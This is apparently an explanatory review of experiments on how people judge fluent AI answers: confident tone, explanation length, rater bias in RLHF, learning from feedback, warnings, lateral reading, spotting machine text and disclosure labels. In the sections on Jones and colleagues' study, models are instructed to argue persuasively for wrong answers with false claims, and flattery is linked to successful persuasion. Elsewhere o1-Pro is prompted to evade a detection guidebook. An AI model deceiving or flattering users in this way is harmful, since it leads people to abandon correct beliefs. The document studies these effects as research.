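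In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people reviewing code with a model's help reported more trust in it when it gave full explanations (3.99 out of 5) than when it gave little or no explanation (3.41). The study measured only trust, so the increase may have been justified. Fuller explanations also contain more content as well as more fluent prose.

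### Separating polish from length and content

Few experiments isolate polish, which requires keeping the claim, the reasons and the length the same, changing only the surface of the text, and asking readers whether the claim is true.

An additional experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of confident tone. In their main experiment, asking a model to sound unsure sometimes changed its argument, and one "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different answer as correct. So they had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite the default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, which left the reasoning largely intact. The results for 81 new participants followed the same pattern as the main experiment. Even here, "I am not sure" is also information about the answer, so a reader who pays attention to it isn't being superficial.

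The evidence on length is harder to interpret because a longer explanation usually gives more reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alexander Goldberg and others in which people rated longer peer reviews as more persuasive and informative even when the extra length added no information. The Goldberg study separates length from content better than the Steyvers study does.

Two studies have readers compare human and machine wording of the same material. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) shows participants a scientific finding in its original wording and in a model's rewrite, and they choose the version that sounds more confident. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) has readers make a similar comparison, judging which version seems clearer, more authentic, more trustworthy and more exciting. Both designs keep the content nearly constant, but they measure impressions,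 and a text can sound more confident without leading anyone to accept a false claim.

Even the way text appears on a screen can affect such impressions. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) had 297 people watch machine-written passages appear at different speeds, and in two cases backwards or in random order. Participants rated the writing best when it appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. Like Reber and Schwarz's result with coloured statements, this suggests that ease of reading affects judgement, though the passages were stories and business texts, and participants didn't have to judge whether they were true.

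Readers may also respond to some kinds of polish more than others. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) gave 99 people pairs of articles of about equal length debunking the same false claim, one by a professional fact-checker and one by a model. Readers preferred the model's article about 62% of the time for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, and often mentioned its structure and neutral tone. Confident wording probably doesn't explain the preference, because software that measures certainty in language scored the models' articles as less certain than the fact-checkers'. But the articles also differed in what they included, so readers may have liked the models' choice of content rather than their polish.

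Charts can mislead in much the same way as prose. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes beginners who were highly satisfied with charts they made with ChatGPT, although the charts had 2.4 design flaws on average. Several said they trusted ChatGPT because the charts looked clear. Some also said it often gets things wrong, but participants rarely checked its work.

None of these experiments tested whether changing only the grammar or layout of a text affects readers' judgments of whether it is true. We are fairly confident that readers respond to a model's tone and to the length of its explanation, but less sure how much a spelling mistake or a tidy heading changes their belief in a particular machine-written answer.

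### Does knowing the subject help?

Experts can sometimes check the content directly, so they have less need to judge it by its polish. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study could do this, but those who knew a topic well were not significantly better at noticing wrong answers about it. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they knew a subject were about as good at judging answers as those who didn't. On GPT-3.5's answers, their AUC was 0.60, against 0.58 for the others.

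This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Twelve programmers are too few to reveal a moderate advantage. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to predict their own scores, and someone who expects to get 55% on a physics test is unlikely to be a physicist. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study were experts, but their opinions defined which answers were accurate, so we can't tell from it how often physicians are fooled.

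Physicians who didn't know the source rated GPT-3 and the doctors about equally, while lay readers clearly preferred GPT-3's better answers. Perhaps the doctors' untidy writing influenced the physicians less, but the two groups rated different selections of answers on different scales, so this is a guess. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how machine-learning experts judge research summaries, has no lay group for comparison and suggests that later studies include one.

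### Why raters need discrimination most

Someone rating a model for training often has to choose the better of two answers. Overestimating the accuracy of both by 20 points doesn't affect her choice, because the error is the same for each, but she does need to tell the right answer from the wrong one. If she did this only as well as Steyvers and colleagues' readers, who had an AUC of 0.59, she would choose the right answer in about 59 pairs out of 100. A rater who sees two answers to the same question side by side should do somewhat better, because she can focus on the points where they disagree.

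Developers can collect thousands of such choices, so that raters' random mistakes largely cancel out and even a weak preference for right answers becomes a clear signal. But a preference that most raters share, such as one for longer or more assured answers, remains however many ratings a developer collects. Hosking and colleagues' raters had a shared bias of this kind, since they missed more errors in assertive answers. So did the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, if its results hold.

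Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be one reason models' explanations sound more certain than their internal probabilities warrant. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve raters, which is that a model writes its answer first and the most probable text to follow is an argument for that answer. Their experiments don't test either explanation.

Developers and researchers also use language models as raters, which is cheaper than paying people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied how such raters respond to well-written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The raters were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. When asked to estimate how far off a forecast was, they were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% when they also had the explanation, a difference well within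 chance. Explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five tasks, and in one they seemed to make the raters worse at noticing unreliable forecasts.

Lukassen and colleagues use the models as stand-ins for non-expert readers and include no human participants, so their results show nothing directly about human readers. The results do give developers a reason not to assume that a model will be unaffected by prose that might mislead a person.

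### When trusting the model is usually right

The evidence of overtrust comes largely from experiments in which models were often wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately fixed accuracy at 50%, because people who accept every answer from a nearly perfect model are seldom mistaken. As models improve, readers who believe fluent answers will be right more often, even if they don't change how they judge them.

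Suppose a reader expects every polished answer to have an 85% chance of being right. If the model is right 60% of the time, her calibration gap is 25 points. If it is right 85% of the time, she is perfectly calibrated, and if it is right 95% of the time, she trusts it too little. Her AUC is 0.5 in all three cases, because she gives every answer the same chance and so can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

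Steyvers and colleagues' own figures lend this argument some support. They chose trivia questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of these questions correctly, compared with 85% of the 5,000 from which they were drawn. Readers' calibration error was 16.5 points, and their average estimate can't have been off by more than that, so they expected at most about 80% of the answers to be right. If readers had expected the same accuracy on the full set, they would have trusted the model slightly too little. They might have given higher estimates for easier questions, but the overtrust in the experiment clearly depended in part on the choice of questions.

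Readers may also be better at telling right answers from wrong ones in everyday use, because wrong answers are easier to guess when questions range from very easy to very hard. The AUC of GPT-4o mini's internal probability, for example, was 0.85 on the full set of questions and 0.78 on the selected set. But the readers still had much room to improve. They were much better calibrated on GPT-4o mini's trivia answers than on the older models' exam answers, but no better at telling which were right.

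Even a reader who becomes careless gains a lot from better models. Suppose an older model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong and she catches 30% of the mistakes, so she believes 280 wrong answers. A newer model gets only 20 of 1,000 wrong, but she has stopped checking, so she believes all 20. She catches a smaller share of the mistakes than before, but believes 260 fewer wrong answers.

How close current models are to that second case depends heavily on the question. Neither Michael and colleagues' tests nor Lee's matching task gives an error rate for everyday factual questions, and a single average would be a poor guide. In 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 55% of Stack Overflow's most popular questions and 42% of its least popular ones, though its answers were about equally comprehensive in both groups. Readers are also least likely to find another source for the obscure questions.

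Whether she should check also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose acting on a wrong answer is 20 times as bad for the councillor as having to check one. If 40% of answers are wrong, leaving them unchecked is on average 8 times as bad as checking, so she should check. If 2% are wrong, it is only 0.4 times as bad, and she is better off trusting the model. But if the answer is the load limit of a footbridge and a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as checking, leaving it unchecked is on average 200 times as bad even at a 2% error rate. She would then have to check every such answer, because she can't tell from the polish of the text which few are wrong.

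## Can users learn when a fluent answer is wrong?

Practice might improve readers' judgement. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for learning to judge well from experience, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein admired the intuitions of experienced firefighters. Some cue must have a stable link with the outcome, and the learner needs many chances to discover that link, with quick and clear feedback.

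Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, calls learning environments kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for recognising typhoid very early by feeling patients' tongues. He went from bed to bed without washing his hands, so he probably infected many of the patients whose illness he then predicted. His feedback was plentiful but misleading, because his correct predictions seemed to confirm his skill.

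### What everyday use teaches

Programming comes closest to a kind environment. If a chatbot's code calls a function that doesn't exist, the programmer gets an error message within seconds and knows what caused it. But code can run without an error and still add up the wrong column, so a programmer may learn much more about crashes than about wrong results.

Users get worse feedback on medical answers. Most sore backs get better within weeks whatever the patient does, so he may credit bad advice with the cure. Users often get no feedback on historical answers. Feedback could mislead the councillor. Engineers leave a margin between a bridge's load limit and the weight that would break it. Trucks might therefore cross safely for years under a limit that was far too high, and each crossing would seem to confirm the chatbot's answer.

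Users can get feedback by checking answers, but what they learn depends on which ones they check. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 look odd and 900 look fine, and 10% of each kind are wrong. A user who checks only the odd ones finds 10 mistakes and misses the other 90. She could easily conclude that odd-looking answers are more likely to be wrong, although the error rate is the same for both kinds.

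Mistakes also become harder to learn from as they become rarer. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and a user checks 100 of the 1,000 answers she gets in a year, she will find about two mistakes, which is too few for her to learn what the model's wrong answers have in common.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with plausible but false answers. Of those who used language models, 68% had noticed such answers. When asked how they noticed, 58% of this group mentioned poor content, such as contradictions, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These accounts leave out false answers that nobody noticed. One participant reported not having seen any but couldn't rule out being affected.

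About half of the users said these experiences had not changed their trust, and 31% said they had lost a good deal of it. Some of the second group seem to have lost it during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking it, so most users probably get little feedback except by chance.

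### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people consulted the same adviser several times, and only some of them found out whether its advice was right. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and stated their confidence. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball. The students in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

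Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false claims if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

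| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each answer | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right, two wrong | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
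| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages show how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser's record clearly affected whether they switched, but 61% still did so after learning that the adviser had been wrong four times in a row. The last question was the one they felt least sure about, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

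The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students and no feedback. Around nine in ten switched, whether the adviser had been right four times or wrong four times.

Since these two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third, in which they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made the last conversation harder for the adviser by choosing a question that the participant had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong in that conversation. With feedback, 67% of participants followed an adviser that had always been right in earlier conversations, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

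Everyone who followed the adviser in that last conversation gave up a right answer. Among people with the bad adviser, feedback helped, and 21% of those who got it made this mistake, compared with 48% of those who didn't. But among people with the good adviser, feedback raised the share who made the mistake from 38% to 67%. Those who got feedback had correctly learned that the adviser had been right four times out of four, so they were more likely to believe it when it was wrong.

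### Does trust start high?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants switched to the model's answer when it disagreed with them in their first conversation. After four right answers, 90% switched, an increase that chance could explain. In the first experiment, trust fell as participants learned of mistakes. When the half-right adviser disagreed with them, 77% switched in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth.

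The conclusion is a little too simple, because trust that starts at 83% has little room to rise. In the third experiment, when participants were sure of a right answer, feedback that the adviser had been right seems to have raised their reliance on the adviser considerably. The comparison in the fourth experiment is also uneven, because the adviser was right more often in the first conversations than in the last. When the researchers compared conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right, a good record raised switching from 74% to 90%.

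### Hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a line labelled "The LLM Assistant says" that gave the supposedly correct answer. These hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. But the adviser's record also mattered here when participants got feedback, as 25% followed a hint from a reliable source and 6% followed one from an unreliable source.

A bare hint contains no argument or tone to judge, so participants must have relied on the source's record. On the study's main measure, a good record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. Conversation made the model more persuasive, but there is no firm evidence that it helped people learn how reliable the model was.

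The fourth experiment used 386 adults recruited online, some of whom acted as advisers. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. A good record made the model much more persuasive but made hardly any difference for human advisers.

This doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over an expert. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and the researchers assigned them answers to defend, which contradicted their own in almost half of cases. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who later learned that such an adviser had been right might reasonably have attributed it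 to luck.

The experiments without feedback used only students at one American university, who earned nothing for being right. Five conversations in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of using a chatbot. Perhaps most importantly, the models were instructed to argue for wrong answers. An ordinary mistake may come with a weaker argument and so be easier to notice. But an adviser that is wrong every time should be much easier to detect than a chatbot that is wrong once in twenty answers.

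### Learning about a source and learning about its answers

Participants who received feedback learned how much to trust a source. To learn when a fluent answer is wrong, they would have to find a feature that distinguishes the source's wrong answers from its right ones.

Some participants could tell good arguments from bad ones before they knew anything about the adviser's record. In their first conversation, 82% switched when the model argued for a true answer and 60% when it argued for a false one. But the researchers estimate that a true answer had an advantage of only about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, compared with 17 points among those who were 90% confident. The difference came mainly from confident people who were right and refused to switch. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about physics or probability, which is little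 help to someone who asks a chatbot because she doesn't know the subject.

Noticing weak arguments also did not make students warier of the adviser. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, 81% of students who got no feedback switched when the adviser argued for a true answer, and 48% switched when it argued for a false one. Yet in the fifth conversation, an adviser that had made four false arguments was no less persuasive than one that had made four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

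The conversations contained some usable cues. The models were more likely to use mathematics or appeal to a scientific law when they argued for a true answer. But participants were not clearly more likely to switch when a model used mathematics. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion, especially at the start of a conversation, though the researchers didn't vary it at random and can't say that it was the cause.

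An even better cue was whether the model gave in when a participant objected. Models gave in during 8% of conversations in which they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. In the fourth experiment, however, GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations. Part of this change came from the researchers removing two questions on which GPT-4.5 often gave in, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given in on the remaining questions too. A user who had learned this cue with GPT-4.5 would have found it useless with GPT-5. Cues that depend on how a particular model behaves may not stay valid long enough to be worth learning.

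### Learning what a confidence score is worth

People can learn a simple cue about individual answers when the feedback is good. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and a percentage for its confidence. They judged whether the claim was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by working out what the percentage meant.

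The AI was right half the time in all four groups of participants. In one group, 50% confidence was the best cutoff for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In another the AI was overconfident, and in a third it was underconfident. In the last group its confidence was reversed, so low confidence meant it was probably right.

| What the AI's confidence was like | Correct judgements in the first 10 rounds | Correct judgements in the last 10 rounds |
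|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People got better at judging which answers to trust, rather than just trusting the AI more or less overall. At first, those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with two numbers. If c is the confidence the AI states and v is the chance the participant gives it of being right, then

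log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust, and w is how strongly she responds to differences in stated confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, she takes the AI's figure at face value. After each round, both numbers change in proportion to how far v was from the outcome. When the AI states 90% and is wrong, she trusts it less in general and gives less weight to its stated confidence.

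With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from roughly 0.5 to about 2.8. By a rough calculation from these figures, a typical participant's trust fell from 65% to 13% for an answer stated with 50% confidence, and rose from about 86% to 99% for one stated with 90% confidence. The change in b corrects her average level of trust, and the higher w makes her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

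Participants found the reversed scores much harder. In this group, 44% still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. They began by expecting confidence to be a good sign, as most people do. By the end they had largely stopped responding to it, but they had not learned to treat high confidence as a sign that an answer was likely to be wrong.

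This is the best evidence that practice can teach people about individual answers, but the conditions were far more favourable than a chatbot's users can expect. Percentages are easier to compare between answers than tone or the quality of an explanation. The scores were also so informative that someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Few cues in a model's prose are likely to be nearly as informative, and if a model writes nearly everything in the same style, users have hardly any variation to learn from.

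The experiment also had no group in which confidence was unrelated to being right, which would have been the closest parallel to polish that no longer tracks competence. People may take longer to stop trusting a worthless cue than to learn that a cue is reversed, because outcomes will often seem to confirm the worthless one, especially if the model is usually right. Li and Steyvers did not test whether the learning lasted a week or carried over to another system.

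### Warnings

Telling people that language models make mistakes is much faster than letting them find out. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings on just over 1,200 American adults in two experiments, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Most participants read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT and edited by the researchers, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everybody. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about such policies and how much they trusted AI-generated content in general.

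Before reading the article, some participants in the first experiment saw a warning that language models can repeat human biases and can't tell accurate from inaccurate content. Others saw ChatGPT's notice after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning lowered people's general trust in AI-generated content, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the warning. The short notice had no clear effect on trust or on the article's influence.

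For the second experiment, the researchers wrote a longer warning, which mentioned that AI tools can invent experts and statistics. The article then cited a fictitious professor's finding of a 30% rise in innovation and patents. Once again the warning reduced general trust without significantly reducing the article's influence. That influence did fall when a note after the article told readers that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and summarised criticisms of the theory. Only readers who got both the warning and the note ended up with views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the article.

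The experiment is weak evidence that the note worked better than the warning. The warning reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations and the note by 0.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The longer warning may have had a small effect that the experiment could not confirm. Agreement with an economic theory is also an imperfect measure of whether readers believed the invented evidence, because someone could dismiss the professor and still favour tax cuts.

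Still, Spearing and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why warnings do so little, which is that readers knew the article might be wrong but did not know enough economics to see where. The note supplied some of that knowledge, but somebody had to check the article first. A person who asks a chatbot a question seldom has anyone to check the answer for her.

### Leaving the page

Some training teaches readers to look outside the text instead of searching it for signs of quality. Training people to recognise machine-written text is different because it teaches them to identify the writer rather than find mistakes. The idea of looking outside the text came from *Lateral Reading*, in which Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites on social and political issues. Easily manipulated features, such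 as an official look, often misled the historians and students.

The fact-checkers did best, although they spent less time on the page. They glanced at an unfamiliar site, then opened other tabs to see what other sources said about it, a habit the researchers call lateral reading. Wineburg told Poynter (2017) that fact-checkers "did nothing of what we tell kids to do". According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, seven of the ten historians never left the two paediatric websites in one task. Although they were skilled at reading documents, they evidently didn't think to check who had published these.

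Groups of ten are too small for precise comparisons, and fact-checkers check claims for a living. Later trials tested whether students can learn the habit. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high-school teachers in an urban district gave six one-hour lessons over three months. Their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content than students in comparison classes. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) put similar lessons into an online college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often at the end than at the beginning. The college result is weaker evidence, because students may improve on a second test for other reasons.

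Students' own reports suggest a smaller change in everyday habits. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compares 136 students who had such lessons in a civics course with 94 who didn't. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly), average reported use of four checking habits rose from 3.36 to 3.54 among students who had the lessons and from 3.22 to 3.28 among those who didn't. Both groups probably overstated their habits, since Sarah McGrew and others had reported in 2018 that college students rarely read laterally.

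None of these trials tested students on a chatbot's answers, and the skill may carry over only in part. A student can look up the reputation of a website's publisher. Looking up a chatbot would tell her roughly how reliable it is, but not whether a particular answer is right, so she would have to look up the claim itself. In the civics course, the habit that grew most among the taught students was finding out who publishes a website, which rose from 3.01 to 3.53. Checking information against another source, which chatbot users need to do, barely changed (3.82 before and 3.81 after).

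Users could still get the feedback that ordinary use lacks by checking claims elsewhere. They would learn most about their own judgement by writing down how sure they were of an answer before looking it up, and by sometimes checking answers they had no reason to doubt.

Evidence on whether these gains last comes from a related kind of teaching. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports on lessons in Rwanda that taught students to think critically about health claims. In schools that gave the lessons, 58.2% of students passed a test of this skill at the end of the term, and 50.5% passed a year later. The pass rate in the other schools stayed at about 19%, so most of the benefit lasted a year. But students taking a test know they are supposed to question the claims, while someone reading a chatbot's fluent answer has to think of doing so unprompted.

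## Does learning to spot machine-written text help?

Many readers now try to work out who wrote a text instead of checking what it claims. They take flawless prose, once a sign of an able writer, as a sign of a chatbot. Hindi reports in *Does a typo prove you're human?* (2026) that "Did AI write that?" has become an insult. This suspicion is useful only if readers can recognise machine-written text and if knowing who wrote a text helps them judge whether it is right.

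### Frequent users and everyone else

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired readers through Upwork to decide whether a person or a machine had written each of 300 nonfiction articles, and to explain their decisions. The articles were all under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*. A language model wrote the other half, working from the title and subtitle of each human article and matching its approximate length.

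Four of the readers seldom or never used models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they caught 56.7% of the machine-written ones but also flagged 52.5% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. (The paper also gives the second figure as 51.7%, a difference of one judgement.) Their confidence still averaged 4.03 out of 5.

Five other readers, who often used models for writing or editing, caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles in the same set and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

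Russell and colleagues found this group by first testing five people with mixed backgrounds. One, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect, so they recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well. This is good evidence that such experience helps, but nine readers can't show how many frequent users are this skilled.

The inexperienced readers treated any fancy or rare word as a sign of a machine, and they suspected anything neutral in tone. Journalists often write in a neutral tone, which helps explain the false alarms. These readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. The frequent users knew words that models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed lists of exactly three items, vaguely hopeful endings and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. Their skill came from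 knowing the habits of particular models, and a general suspicion of good writing would not have worked as well.

### Learning from feedback about authorship

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether ordinary readers could learn to spot machine-written text. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage was the original continuation of a human text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Some participants, chosen at random, learned after every pair whether they had picked the human passage, while the others learned their results only at the end.

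Participants without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair.

Participants found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to choose the easier passage as the human one rather than suspect it for its polish. Those without feedback also seemed to expect machine text to be formal and static, like an administrative document. They did better when GPT-4o's passage fit that description and worse when it didn't. Feedback weakened both this expectation and the belief that easy reading was a sign of a human writer.

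Feedback also reduced confident mistakes. The two groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback were least accurate when they were most certain, getting fewer than half of those answers right. In the feedback group, the most confident answers were correct much more often.

Unlike Russell and colleagues, the Czech researchers found no advantage for people who used language models often. They asked about use of any kind, whereas Russell's best readers regularly wrote and edited with models. A model's habits are also harder to spot in a 100-word passage than in a whole article, especially when the model is instructed to match the style of the preceding text. Even with feedback, participants got about a third of the pairs wrong, and nobody tested them on a different model afterwards.

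### Telltale features go out of date

Several cues failed while Russell and colleagues were still collecting data. One reader had noticed which names models tend to give invented people, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Then OpenAI released o1-Pro, which tended to use the names of real people. Another reader had caught between 87% and 100% of machine-written articles in the first three sets but caught only 17% of o1-Pro's, because this reader took their contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. A third, who relied heavily on words ChatGPT often uses and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the set that included Claude's.

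The researchers then paid the five frequent users to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool anyone using the guidebook. The reader whom o1-Pro had already fooled now caught none of its articles, and another reader's false alarm rate rose from 7% to 23%. But the majority verdict was right on all 60 articles in this set, because the five relied on different clues and the model had not removed all of them. For instance, it called people "Dr." or "Prof." more often than human writers do.

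A group of experienced readers may therefore stay accurate longer than any list of clues. But all the models in the study date from 2024, so its results don't show how well the same readers would do now.

Advice on spotting machine text can reverse quickly. Russell and colleagues, summarizing the clues their readers used, described machine text as avoiding dashes, and one reader took a mixture of dashes and brackets as evidence of a human author. Many people now regard the long dash as a mark of ChatGPT. Human writers change too. Some avoid words that might look suspicious, while others may pick up a model's vocabulary from reading so much of its text. Publishing a list of telltale features makes the list go out of date faster, since anyone can paste it into a prompt and ask a model to avoid those features.

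### Labels and accurate headlines

Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that a machine wrote the answer, so being able to recognise machine text can't help her judge it. The councillor might discover that a model wrote one of her two bridge reports, but the wrong steel figure could be in either. Russell and colleagues did not examine whether their articles were accurate. In the Czech experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that its passages didn't need to be factually correct, so participants learned nothing from the feedback about spotting false statements.

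A disclosure label is a notice that AI wrote all or part of a text, so readers don't have to work that out themselves. Experiments with labels therefore show what readers do once they believe they know who wrote something. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two such experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 news headlines, eight true and eight false, in either their original wording or ChatGPT's. They rated how accurate each headline was, or how likely they were to share it.

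Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for labelling a false headline as false. The AI label had about the same effect on true and false headlines, so it reduced readers' average trust without helping them tell the two apart. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. Zhang and colleagues, who included a label in their own experiment, describe the label as a blunt warning.

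Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's wording as more accurate than the original wording by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage. But human headlines with the wrong label lost a similar amount, even though they had no such advantage to begin with.

In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi explained the "AI-generated" label to some participants. The label had no detectable effect on those who read that AI had only improved a journalist's text or written a first draft. Those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article rated labeled headlines lower, by about as much as participants who had received no explanation. Readers evidently assume that "AI-generated" means no person was involved.

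The penalty is also small when a writer admits to having had AI help. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people rated the same human-written health article, with or without a line stating that AI tools had assisted its author. The line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Two language models acting as raters marked the article down by a similar amount. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), by contrast, models reviewing scientific papers did not penalise AI assistance, but all of them penalised papers disclosed as entirely the work of AI.

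Labels don't always lower trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang in which labelling both human-written content and AI-generated misinformation as AI-generated had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found them.

### What readers hold against the writer

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 Japanese readers to rate their impressions of the writers of letters, news reports, essays and stories. They then told the readers what share of each text AI had supposedly written or edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had written every text in full, and the highlighted sentences were a random selection.

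The larger the share of the text attributed to AI, the more readers lowered their ratings of the author, including those for trustworthiness and competence. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Trust and likability fell most for personal writing, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. The same people rated the author before and after the disclosure, so some may have lowered their second rating because they thought they were expected to.

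After the disclosure, some readers complained that the style was mechanical or unnatural, although the highlighted sentences came from the same model as the rest. When the researchers told readers that a text contained no AI writing, some praised the author's ability and sincerity. One reader of a policy report written by GPT-4o called its author very intelligent.

The most common complaint, in 144 of 929 explanations, was that the author now seemed less credible or expert. Another 103 mentioned laziness or lack of effort. Some of this reasoning is sound. One reader wrote that AI was effective for finding specialised information, but that it was unclear whether the author had checked it. If a model wrote most of a report, its clear explanations are weaker evidence that the person who signed it understands the subject. But the report may still be right even if that person doesn't understand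 it. *LLM or Human?* cites a study by Rae in which readers thought creators who used AI were less qualified, but trusted the quality of the text as much as before.

Effort also seems to matter a good deal in creative writing. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which 27,000 participants rated poems and stories by ChatGPT. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when readers knew that AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including presenting the AI as more human or the work as a collaboration.

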